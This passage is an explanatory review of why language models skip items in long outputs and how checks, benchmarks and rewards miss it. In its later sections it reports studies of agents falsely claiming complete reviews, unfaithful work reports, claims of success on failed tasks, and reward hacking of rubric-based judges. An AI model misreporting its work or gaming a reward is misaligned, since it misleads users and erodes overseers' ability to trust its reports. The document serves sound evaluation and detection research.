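Longer replies did not make the sequences reliable. LongWriter-8B, which had this training, averaged only 45 out of 100 sections in VOLTBench. One possible reason is that Bai and colleagues removed labels such as "paragraph 1" from their long examples. This probably made the documents read better, but it also gave the models less practice in working through numbered sections.

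Later projects tried other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Newer models such as GPT-5 have passed the 2,000-word ceiling and write stories several times that long.

The LongWriter experiments can't show whether short training examples cause skips, because a request for an article on the Roman Empire has no numbered items to skip. But a connection is plausible. A model might learn from short examples that replies end after a few hundred words. If the requested document has to end with chapter 40, the model can meet both constraints by jumping to chapter 40 at the usual length. Training that rewards a reply for looking complete could push in the same direction.

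If this explanation is right, skips should happen near the length at which the model normally stops. The Lila skip came after roughly 560 words. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 612 words when asked for 50 sections in one of VOLTBench's tests with greedy decoding. The match is suggestive, but it rests on one skip. The same model also wrote about twice as much in the test of sampling randomness, so its usual length is uncertain.

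### How a small risk grows with the length of the list

Whatever causes a skip, a longer sequence gives it more chances to happen. Suppose that after each item, the model gives the correct next number a probability of 99% and the last number in the sequence 1%, and the software samples from the two. The model then has a 1% chance of jumping to the end at each of these steps, and those chances add up over a long sequence.

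A sequence of *N* items has *N* − 1 transitions from one item to the next. If the chance of a jump is *p* at every transition, and what happens at one transition doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting through without a skip is

$$P(\text{no skip})=(1-p)^{N-1}$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance of skipping nothing is $0.99^{39}$, or about 68%, for 40 items, about 37% for 100, and about 0.7% for 500. The last transition can't skip anything, but leaving it out doesn't change these rounded figures. Cutting *p* to 0.1% raises the chance for 500 items to about 61%, so even a very reliable model could often fail on a long enough list.

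The skip in this example depends on random sampling. The correct number is always the most probable, so the model would never skip with greedy decoding. A skip under greedy decoding would mean that the model had scored the wrong number highest.

It also assumes that the transitions are independent and that the risk stays the same. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) provide evidence against the first assumption. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 eight kinds of repetitive task with exact answers, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and writing out moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Across about 200,000 prompts, they measured how often the whole answer was correct at each length. They report that a formula like the one above, with an independent chance of error for each token, "does not fit the empirical data well".

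Their explanation is that the errors are related. A transformer uses the same parameters throughout its output, so a slight fault in how it represents an early token can affect every later step that draws on that token. Small errors in attention build up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error in an answer follows a bell curve in each of *q* directions, where *q* is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. They also assume that the spread of the curve grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The chance that the largest error stays below the threshold is then

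$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{\,q/(2rc^2)}t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

Here *r* is a noise rate and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to $a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares this version with the constant 1% risk, using the number of items as *c* and setting *r* to 0.00055 so that both give 68% for 40 items. The values are illustrative and don't come from measurements of skipping.

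| Items | Constant, independent risk of 1% | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 83% | 99% |
| 40 | 68% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

When errors accumulate, the model is almost perfect on short lists and then gets worse quickly. A developer who tested it on 10 or 20 items would have little warning of what happens at 100. On very long lists, it gets worse more slowly than it would with a constant risk.

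Raju and Netrapalli's formula matched most of their results well. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow a fixed method, the formula worked. The good fit is not decisive evidence that errors reinforce one another, because a version of the formula that treats the small errors inside the model as unrelated fitted the data equally well on average. They preferred the version with reinforcing errors because its values of *q* were easier to interpret.

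Their tasks also differ from writing a novel. Each answer counted only as right or wrong, so the scoring didn't distinguish a skipped move in the Tower of Hanoi from an illegal one. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't provide a formula for skips in prose.

The second assumption, that the risk is constant, is also doubtful because the risk in the picture strips depended on the layout. A panel with the wrong shape lay between the last answer and the correct next one in 71.4% of skips but only 28.2% of correct answers. From those figures, the odds of a skip were about six times higher when there was such a panel.

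The VOLTBench results support the same conclusion for long texts. If the risk of a jump at each transition were always 1%, a model would write about 33 items before its first jump when asked for 40, about 63 when asked for 100, and about 99 when asked for 500. Asking for more items would never reduce the number it wrote in order. Yet GPT-4o mini wrote far fewer sections when asked for 100 than when asked for 50. Early stops or outlines may account for most of that drop, but a constant risk of stopping wouldn't produce it either. The longer request must have changed how the model wrote from near the beginning.

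## When is leaving out the middle a reasonable abbreviation?

A model might start to abbreviate when a request calls for longer output. If somebody asks for thousands of moves that all follow one rule, a reply that gives the rule and the first few moves may be more useful than the full list. A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about whether models were abbreviating in this way or getting the puzzle wrong.

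### The puzzle and the study

To move *N* discs from the first peg to the third, a player moves the *N* − 1 smaller discs to the middle peg, moves the largest disc to the third, then moves the smaller discs on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the number of moves,

$$M(N)=2M(N-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,$$

which works out to $2^N-1$. Each extra disc roughly doubles the list.

The list is long, but it follows a simple rule. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle, which runs first, third, second when *N* is odd and first, second, third when *N* is even. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

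Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They told the models to include "the complete list of moves" in the final answer. They aimed for 25 answers at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played the moves one by one and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

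The models did well with a few discs and almost always failed beyond about eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, then less near the point where they began to fail, although they were far from their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

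*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the models knew the solution and chose not to write it all out. Its main evidence was an output captured by a Twitter user who reran the puzzle. In it, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". The model disclosed that it was abbreviating, but an automatic grader would mark the answer as a failure.

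The reply is an odd document to rely on, because Claude Opus did most of the writing and Lawsen called it satire in a later post, which Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*. But anyone can check the reply's arithmetic.

### What an output limit can excuse

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a full list takes about $10(2^N-1)$:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
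| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

An answer for 15 discs could not have fitted within 64,000 tokens, or even within the 128,000-token output limits of current OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the best a model could do in one reply would be to give the rule and stop. An answer for eight discs needs only about 4% of the 64,000 tokens, so the limit is not a reason to leave moves out.

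An earlier version of Lawsen's paper made the limit look much more important because it assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at each step of their reasoning. On that assumption, eight discs would take about 326,000 tokens. Commenters pointed out that models don't work this way on large puzzles, and Lawsen corrected the estimate.

The corrected paper concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests instead that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon. This is possible, but one captured reply can't show how often it happens. The model's explanation in that reply is also weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it in the same way as the moves.

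Shojaee and colleagues answered the criticism in a revised paper that leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs. They point out that the first error usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. Running out of room can't explain errors that early. In some 12-disc puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50, although it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs.

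### Abbreviations that the grader could not see

The early errors don't rule out abbreviation, because the researchers' software deleted any text after a # sign in a list of moves. If a model had written "# the pattern continues" and then given the last move, the software would have removed the note and left an unexplained gap.

The simulator would then have treated the gap as an illegal move. Suppose a model gives moves 1 to 10 of the shortest seven-disc solution, followed by move 127. After move 10, the smallest disc is on the middle peg, but move 127 takes it from the first peg, so the simulator would reject the eleventh move in the list. The paper's charts show where the first error occurred but not what kind it was, so a skip would look the same as a wrong move.

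Shojaee and colleagues also filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format, but did not report how many. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% can't be a share of 25 answers, because any such share would be a multiple of 4%, so they must have graded a different number. They might have removed answers that openly declined to list every move. Their study is therefore good evidence that models rarely produced a correct full list for large puzzles, but it can't show how often they abbreviated.

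### Evidence of real mistakes

Later experiments make it unlikely that abbreviation was the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time. They started each request from the position the previous reply had reached, and continued until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They made ten attempts at each puzzle size. There was little reason to abbreviate such short replies, yet the model still failed consistently at about eight discs.

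Their success rate is for whole puzzles, so it doesn't measure how often the model got a single short request wrong. If each request covered ten moves, an eight-disc puzzle would take 26 requests. Assuming independent errors, a model that got each request right 98% of the time would finish about 59% of these puzzles.

In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They had trouble with as few as four discs, usually because they moved discs back and forth without making progress. Their moves were mostly legal and they kept using large numbers of tokens, so they don't appear to have been cutting the answer short.

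Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did support Lawsen on a different puzzle, River Crossing. Some of the versions Shojaee and colleagues used were impossible to solve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on large solvable ones. The impossible versions had no correct list of moves, so a reply with no solution was the right one.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the general approach with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They too found that accuracy often dropped sharply once a puzzle passed a certain size. They list ending too soon and breaking the rules as separate kinds of failure, as any study of abbreviation needs to do.

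None of this shows that the models couldn't reason. Raju and Netrapalli argue that accumulating errors would produce the same drop even if reasoning did not collapse. But either explanation for a missing move is very different from deliberate abbreviation.

### A false announcement of success

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that was clearly not a reasonable abbreviation. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, for the complete sequence of moves for a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. The paper reports that the model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on a peg that held disc 3. It continued with invalid moves until line 63, where it wrote that all the discs had reached the target peg.

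The token limit wasn't the problem. BeyondBench chooses puzzle sizes that fit a model's output limit, and its estimate of 12 tokens per move gives 1,524 tokens for seven discs. The failed reply used 1,847 tokens, more than the estimate for the full solution.

The shortest solution for six discs takes 63 moves ($2^6-1$). In a correct seven-disc solution, the six smaller discs are on the middle peg after 63 moves, and the largest has yet to move. The model may have treated the end of this stage as the end of the puzzle, or the match may be a coincidence.

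Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version of the model that writes out its reasoning. They report that it made 89 correct moves, stopped to check whether its solution was the shortest, used 2,400 tokens on alternatives and lost track of the discs.

In both cases, the printed positions don't fit the claimed numbers of correct moves. In the shortest solution, disc 5 leaves the first peg at move 16, yet the paper shows it still there after move 22. Disc 7 leaves at move 64, yet the paper shows it still there after move 89. Either the models went wrong earlier than Srivastava and colleagues say or the printed positions are wrong. The cases are still useful for illustrating a false ending and losing track, but they don't show precisely where the errors began.

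### Giving a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 discs. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with replies under 5,000 tokens. The paper gives no scores or number of attempts, and Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for strong statistical evidence.

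A correct program is a good answer for somebody who wants the puzzle solved, because a computer can run it to print every move without mistakes. But it doesn't show that the model could have written out the moves itself. The recursive solution is in many textbooks, so the model may only have had to reproduce it.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm in the prompt and asked models to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same problem size as before, so knowing the rule was evidently not enough. They compare a model using software to a student who wants to use it in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see the working.

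Models can do much better on long problems when they can run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems that require many sequential steps. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127 steps, and they got 1 and 0 out of 100 right at 255. When one of them could write and run code, it got 44 out of 50 right, compared with 1% without tools. A user may therefore be better off if a model leaves out the middle of a list and offers a program, but the program isn't evidence that the model could have produced the missing items itself.

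### Three questions about an omission

The dispute over the puzzle mixes up whether an omission is acceptable with why it happened. Three questions help with the first of these:

- **Did the request demand every item?** "Explain how to solve it" leaves room for a summary. "Give the complete list of moves" doesn't.
- **Can a reader recover the missing items from a stated rule?** The rule has to lead to one definite result. "The pattern continues" is enough only if the reader already knows the pattern.
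- **Did the output disclose the omission?** The notice has to reach whoever uses the output, which may be another program.

The table applies them to several cases. The first, second, fourth and fifth are made-up examples.

| Case | Every item demanded? | Missing items recoverable? | Omission disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-disc list that stops after ten moves and states the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
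| Eight-disc list that jumps from move 10 to move 255 | Yes | Only if the reader knows the rule | No |
| Lila story without chapters 11 to 39 | Yes | No | No |
| Edited code file with the comment "rest of file unchanged" | Depends on the request | Yes, from the original file | Yes, to a human reader |
| New program with the comment "handle the other cases here" | Usually | No | Yes, to a human reader |
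| BeyondBench's seven-disc reply | Yes | Not from the reply | No |

The 15-disc reply doesn't do what the user asked, but it is reasonable because the full list can't fit and the reader can work out the rest. The same reply for eight discs would be honest but incomplete, because the other moves would easily have fit. If the user had asked only how the puzzle works, the reply would be a good answer at either size.

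Readers can't reconstruct a story's missing chapters from a rule. They can guess what happened to Lila, but their guesses would differ. A summary of chapters 11 to 39 would disclose the gap and preserve the plot, but the user would still lack 29 chapters.

Recovering the skipped items also depends on whether the items shown are correct. A reader who continues a list of moves from a position the model got wrong will carry the mistake forward. Someone could use the rule for the seven-disc puzzle to write a new solution, but not to turn BeyondBench's invalid moves into a correct solution.

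### Placeholder comments in code

Programmers meet the same problem when a model replaces part of a program with a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Whether this is reasonable depends mostly on whether the missing code exists somewhere else.

Suppose a user has a 300-line file and asks for a change to one function. A reply with the new function and the comment "rest of file unchanged" saves the user a lot of reading, and the new function can be copied into the original. But if the user asked for the whole file, or an automatic tool overwrites the original with the reply, the user could lose most of the program.

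When the code is new, the reader has no original from which to restore the skipped part. A comment such as "handle the other cases here" marks the gap but doesn't show how to fill it. In Python, a function that contains only a comment causes an error, but adding "pass" lets the program run while the function does nothing. Someone who runs the program without reading the code might not notice anything wrong.

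In the study by Shojaee and colleagues, software removed comments from lists of moves before grading them. This is reasonable for stray remarks, but it also removes any comment disclosing that moves were left out, so the list is graded as if the model had skipped them without notice. Neither this study nor the other puzzle experiments measured how often models leave placeholder comments in ordinary programming work, so they can't show whether the habit is common in current models.

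### Testing whether the model could have continued

Suppose a model asked for all 255 moves of an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi solution writes only the first ten and the last. The three questions don't show whether the model was unable to write the missing moves or could have written them but tends to leave them out. To find out, a researcher needs control prompts, which change one feature of the original request and keep the rest the same.

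A researcher can repeat the request, adding that the full list will fit and that the user needs every move. If the model now writes all 255 moves correctly, it was able to do so before, and the original omission looks like a habit of abbreviating. The researcher would need to run both versions many times to rule out luck. If the model still fails, the result is ambiguous, because a strong habit could persist despite the new instruction.

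Another test is to ask for one item from the middle, such as move 100. This takes little output, but the puzzle has a shortcut: the disc number is one more than the number of times the move number can be halved exactly. 100 can be halved twice, so move 100 uses disc 3. A model that knows the shortcut could answer correctly and still be unable to write the list. For a story, asking for chapter 23 alone would show that the model can write a chapter, but not that it can keep the plot consistent through forty of them.

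A short window of items is usually more informative. The researcher gives the model the position after move 100 and asks for moves 101 to 110, then does the same at other points in the list. If the model often fails, it probably couldn't have written the whole middle correctly. If it succeeds everywhere, it can choose the moves, but it hasn't had to keep track of the discs through the earlier moves, because the prompt gave it the position.

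*LEAD* (2026) separates these two skills. It supplies the best strategy and the current position, then asks for one move and the position that follows, recording wrong moves and wrong positions as different errors. A researcher could compare this with a prompt that gives only the starting position and the moves so far. If the model succeeds only when it receives the current position, losing track of the position explains its failures better than a reluctance to write does.

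The researcher could also test length without the puzzle by asking for 255 lines in the same format with easy contents, such as a simple repeating cycle. The 51 models that Meng and colleagues studied could all produce 294 integers in one reply, which suggests that a list of 255 short entries isn't too long in itself for current models. Failure on the easy list would suggest a problem with long lists in general, while success would suggest that the puzzle is the cause.

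The model started all forty sections of the Lila story when He and colleagues raised the score of each next heading, which hints that it could have continued instead of skipping. It's therefore unlikely that the model skipped sections because it couldn't write any more. But the test doesn't show that it could have kept to the sequence without help, because the raised scores pushed it to continue.

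Control prompts can also reveal a disposition that depends on a cue. A researcher could give the lazy model trained by Kane and colleagues the same list of tasks with and without the cue that nobody would review the reply, even without knowing how the model was trained. If it finished the list only without the cue, lack of ability could not explain the items it skipped.

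## Which checks does a skipped sequence pass?

A skip does the most harm when nobody notices it. Suppose a user asks for forty chapters of 200 words each. The model writes chapters 1 to 10 and chapter 40 at the right length, adds the end marker, and closes with "All forty chapters are now complete." The table shows how this reply does on nine checks that a person or program might use.

| Check | Verdict | Reason |
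|---|---|---|
| First item present | Pass | The reply opens with chapter 1 |
| Last number correct | Pass | The last heading is chapter 40 |
| End marker present | Pass | The marker follows chapter 40 |
| Headings well formed | Pass | All 11 headings have the right format |
| Numbers increasing | Pass | 40 is greater than 10 |
| No duplicates | Pass | No number appears twice |
| Total length | Usually fail | The reply has 2,200 words out of 8,000 |
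| Average quality per written item | Pass | The average covers only the 11 chapters in the reply |
| Model's statement that it finished | Pass | The model can write the sentence whether or not it is true |

A sequence can skip chapters and still pass all of the first six checks. Chapters 1 and 40 must be present, but any selection of the 38 chapters between them will pass if it is in order. There are $2^{38}$ such selections, or about 275 billion, and only one of them is complete.

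The checks for the first item, the last number and the end marker cover only the two ends of the reply. The checks on headings, order and duplicates also cover the middle, but they test only the items that the model wrote, so a missing chapter can't cause a heading error or a duplicate number.

Total length is the most useful check in the table because it compares the reply with the request, but it can still miss a skip. Eleven chapters averaging 727 words would reach 8,000 words, and the reply as it stands would pass a rule that only sets a minimum of 2,000 words.

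### Dividing by the wrong number

An average has a similar weakness if it divides by the number of items written instead of the number required. Suppose a judge gives each of the 11 chapters a quality score of 0.9 out of 1. The average is 0.9 if the evaluator divides by 11, but about 0.25 if the evaluator divides by 40 and counts each missing chapter as zero. If *W* is the set of items written, *N* the number required and $q_i$ the quality of item *i*, the two averages are related by

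$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in W}q_i=\frac{|W|}{N}\times\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}q_i$$

The factor $|W|/N$ is coverage, the share of required items that are present. Here it is 11/40, or 27.5%. An average over written items does not include this factor.

Skipping chapters can even raise such an average. If the model had written the 29 missing chapters (11 to 39) and each had scored 0.7, they would have lowered the novel's average to about 0.76.

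### What VOLTBench's metrics reveal

He and colleagues define six metrics for VOLTBench, their benchmark of long sequences. Three of them describe the length of the output over *n* runs of the same prompt. If run *i* produces $L_i$ words, μ is the average length and $L^*$ is the length requested, then length standard deviation (LSD), length variation coefficient (LVC) and mean length accuracy (MLA) are

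$$\mathrm{LSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-\mu)^2},\qquad \mathrm{LVC}=\frac{\mathrm{LSD}}{\mu},\qquad \mathrm{MLA}=100\times\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|\mu-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

Format standard deviation (FSD) has the same formula as LSD but uses the number of sections in each run instead of the number of words. Structured content accuracy (SCA), used for tasks such as writing code, is the number of correct sections divided by the number required. Unstructured content accuracy (UCA) is an LLM judge's score for free writing.

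Suppose a model returns the same 11 chapters in all five runs:

| Metric | Result for five identical skips | Exposes the missing items? |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 0 words, a perfect score | No |
| LVC | 0%, a perfect score | No |
| MLA | 27.5% | Yes, if the written items are of normal length |
| FSD | 0.00, a perfect score | No |
| SCA | 27.5%, if the items were functions and all 11 were correct | Yes |
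| UCA | High, if the 11 chapters are good | Not reliably |

Only MLA and SCA compare the output with the amount requested. Results for the 100-section tasks show how much this matters. The SCA row comes from the coding task and the other rows come from the story task.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LongWriter-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average sections | 2.00 | 45.00 |
| Average words | 176 | 6,320 |
| LVC (lower is better) | 1.9% | 45.4% |
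| FSD (lower is better) | 0.00 | 21.42 |
| UCA (higher is better) | 88.7% | 66.7% |
| MLA (higher is better) | 0.9% | 31.6% |
| SCA (higher is better) | 3.0% | 32.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections every time, so it scored perfectly for consistency in section count. The judge also preferred its writing. Someone who saw only LVC, FSD and UCA would choose it over LongWriter-8B for a 100-chapter novel, although it wrote less than 1% of the words requested.

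He et al. told the judge that it need not consider whether a reply met the user's length requirements. That is sensible for measuring quality separately from length, but the 88.7% then applies to about 176 words of prose, not the requested novel.

The paper excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its comparison of writing quality because the model's output was too short, but it doesn't apply this rule consistently. It keeps Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged 142 words, and DeepSeek-R1, whose UCA of 93.3%, the highest in the comparison, came from about four sections out of 100.

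MLA can also miss skipped sections. It uses the average length, so a run that is far too long can cancel out one that is far too short. Long or repetitive sections can also make up for missing ones. When asked for 500 sections, LongWriter-8B wrote an average of 50,604 words, which gave it an MLA of 50.6%, but it wrote only 16.5 sections, or 3.3% of the number required.

SCA has the right denominator, and the scores help settle how to read it, which the paper's commentary leaves unclear. Llama 3.1-8B's 99.7% on the 200-section task fits about 199 correct functions out of 200. The commentary describes it as accuracy on only two or three sections, but that can't be right, because with at most three functions in each of five runs, a single mistake would bring the average down to 93.3% or lower. The count of two or three sections probably comes from the story task.

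Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores also fit the formula. Its SCA was 3.0% for 100 functions, 1.5% for 200 and 0.6% for 500, or three correct functions each time. The same reading probably applies to Qwen2.5-7B's 99.8% on the 100-function task.

### Steady failure can look like stability

He and colleagues also ran prompts from HelloBench, an older benchmark for long writing, ten times each. They compared a base model with the same model under their decoding method, which pushes the model to keep writing until it reaches the requested length.

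| Target | Version | Average words | LSD | LVC | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | Base model | 870 | 158 | 18% | 43.5% |
| 2,000 words | With the method | 2,326 | 238 | 10% | 83.7% |
| 16,000 words | Base model | 913 | 174 | 19% | 5.7% |
| 16,000 words | With the method | 16,158 | 1,212 | 8% | 99.0% |

The base model writes about 900 words whichever length the prompt requests. At the longer target, its LSD is about a seventh of the other version's because it fails in the same way each time. He and colleagues call this apparent stability "pseudo-stability".

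Dividing the deviation by the average length corrects the impression here, because the resulting LVC, calculated from the published figures, is higher for the base model. The correction doesn't always work, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LVC of 1.9% shows. A model that skips the same chapters in every run would also do well on both measures, so repeating a prompt can't replace comparing each output with the request.

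### When the model reports that it finished

A model's claim that it finished the list is more convincing than a matching last number because it appears to cover every item. The best evidence on how far to trust such claims comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, for example to open files or run commands. An agent usually ends with a report on its work, which researchers can compare with a log of what it did.

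*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was asked to review collections of 100 to 519 files and explain how it had scoped the review. A program counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model. By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

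An LLM judge then sorted the incomplete runs by what the agents had told the user:

- In 409 runs (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed a complete review. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported, "Read all 240".
- In 213 runs (27.5%), the agent didn't mention the gap. One version of GPT-5.6 said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them.
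- In 152 runs (19.6%), the agent disclosed the gap. Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap".

In the GPT-5.6 example, the agent describes a surface check. Compiling a module shows that it exists and has valid syntax, but the model can compile it without reading its contents.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Runs that disclosed a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users had been warned that the review was incomplete.

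Every collection fitted within the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so limited context doesn't explain their results. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

The rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues used only five collections, which they designed to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The study is strong evidence that current models report whole lists as processed when they have skipped parts. However, it measures items the agents failed to read, not items missing from a sequence they wrote, and the published results don't show whether the unread files tended to fall in the middle of a list.

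Ordinary programming work shows the same pattern. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, the largest group overstated how complete the work was (110 claims). In another retracted claim, an agent counted a button among "7 locations updated", although it had only imported the code for the button's tooltip and never added the tooltip to the button.

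Other studies look only at failed tasks, so their rates apply only to failures. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs of one agent system using the model Kimi K3. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. A reader couldn't have used that statement to tell good work from bad in those runs. But because the sample contains no successes, it doesn't show that most such statements are false.

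*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the records of simulated airlines, shops and phone companies. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the system. That second check may explain the difference, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways. In a separate test on everyday apps, older models claimed success in 75.8% of failed tasks, excluding runs in which the agent stopped without reporting a status.

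Agents also often use surface checks on their own work. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, found that agents frequently confirmed only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully, without checking the contents. In one system, an agent could report that it had not produced a result and still signal that it had finished, and the coordinating software would then treat that part as complete.

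A model's claim that it has finished is more useful when it triggers a check instead of replacing one. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences over seven years. The agent declared the task done after filling eight. A separate auditing step compared the spreadsheet with the list of required cells, rejected the claim, and kept the task open until all 21 were filled.

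### A reward that favours skipping

Surface checks can miss a skip, and if developers use them to score outputs during training, the model can learn to skip items. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when their reward is above the model's average, so the effect depends on how the reward for a skipped sequence compares with the reward for a complete one.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point to a reply that starts with chapter 1, ends with chapter 40 and has the end marker, and 0 to any other reply, and that each chapter written has a 1% chance of ruining the reply, for example by starting a repetitive loop. The table compares this reward with one that multiplies the point by coverage.

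| Chapters the model tries to write | Chance of reaching the end | Average endpoint reward | Average coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | $0.99^{40}$ = 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 10 and 40 | $0.99^{11}$ = 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 40 | $0.99^{2}$ = 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Under the endpoint reward, skipping chapters earns more than attempting the full novel, and the largest skip earns the most. If the model attempts the full novel in 99 replies out of 100 and jumps from chapter 10 to chapter 40 in the other, its average reward is about 0.67. The jump earns 0.90 on average, so it becomes more likely. The coverage reward reverses this order, so the largest skip earns the least.

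The skip earns more in this example only because a shorter reply has fewer chances to go wrong, so there is no need to assume that the model dislikes effort. Without that risk, all three replies would earn the same endpoint reward, and even a small penalty for length would favour skipping. Training can't reinforce an output that never occurs, so the model must already skip occasionally.

### Evidence from training

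Real training rewards can have this kind of flaw. Developers often have an LLM judge score replies against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) catalogues the mistakes such judges make. One type is close to a skip, because the judge gives full credit for fewer items than the criterion requires. In one case, the judge accepted several relevant examples without checking that the reply explained at least three distinct ones.

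*MetaRubric* (2026) found that the judges used to train a model often gave credit for criteria even when the required content was entirely absent, which the paper calls "Vacuous Credit". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on health questions, with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.4-mini awarding the reward. Three stronger models then graded replies to a separate set of questions, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the scores from these three models fell.

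This is good evidence that training can raise a reward while replies get worse at meeting the criteria. The panel was stricter than the training judges, but a fixed difference in strictness wouldn't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. But the replies answered health questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to leave out the middle of a sequence.

Training can also reward a model for claiming success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) tests a more direct incentive. The model is responsible for unfinished items on a checklist, and it gets a reward of 1 for claiming that the list is complete and −1 otherwise.

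Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the false reports in their study. Graders may have preferred a confident claim of completion to an honest account of partial work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, in which case the reward never distinguished finishing from claiming to finish. The second explanation could also apply to skips. A model trained only on short lists that it always completes gets the same reward for reaching the last number as for writing every item, and the two diverge only on longer lists.

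OpenAI says its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came later and still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with long, tedious ones.

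Some developers now look for such shortcuts during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that gave zero reward to replies that earned credit by satisfying the wording of a criterion without doing the work. The developers also gave attackers the rubrics before training so that they could find ways to earn credit without completing the task.

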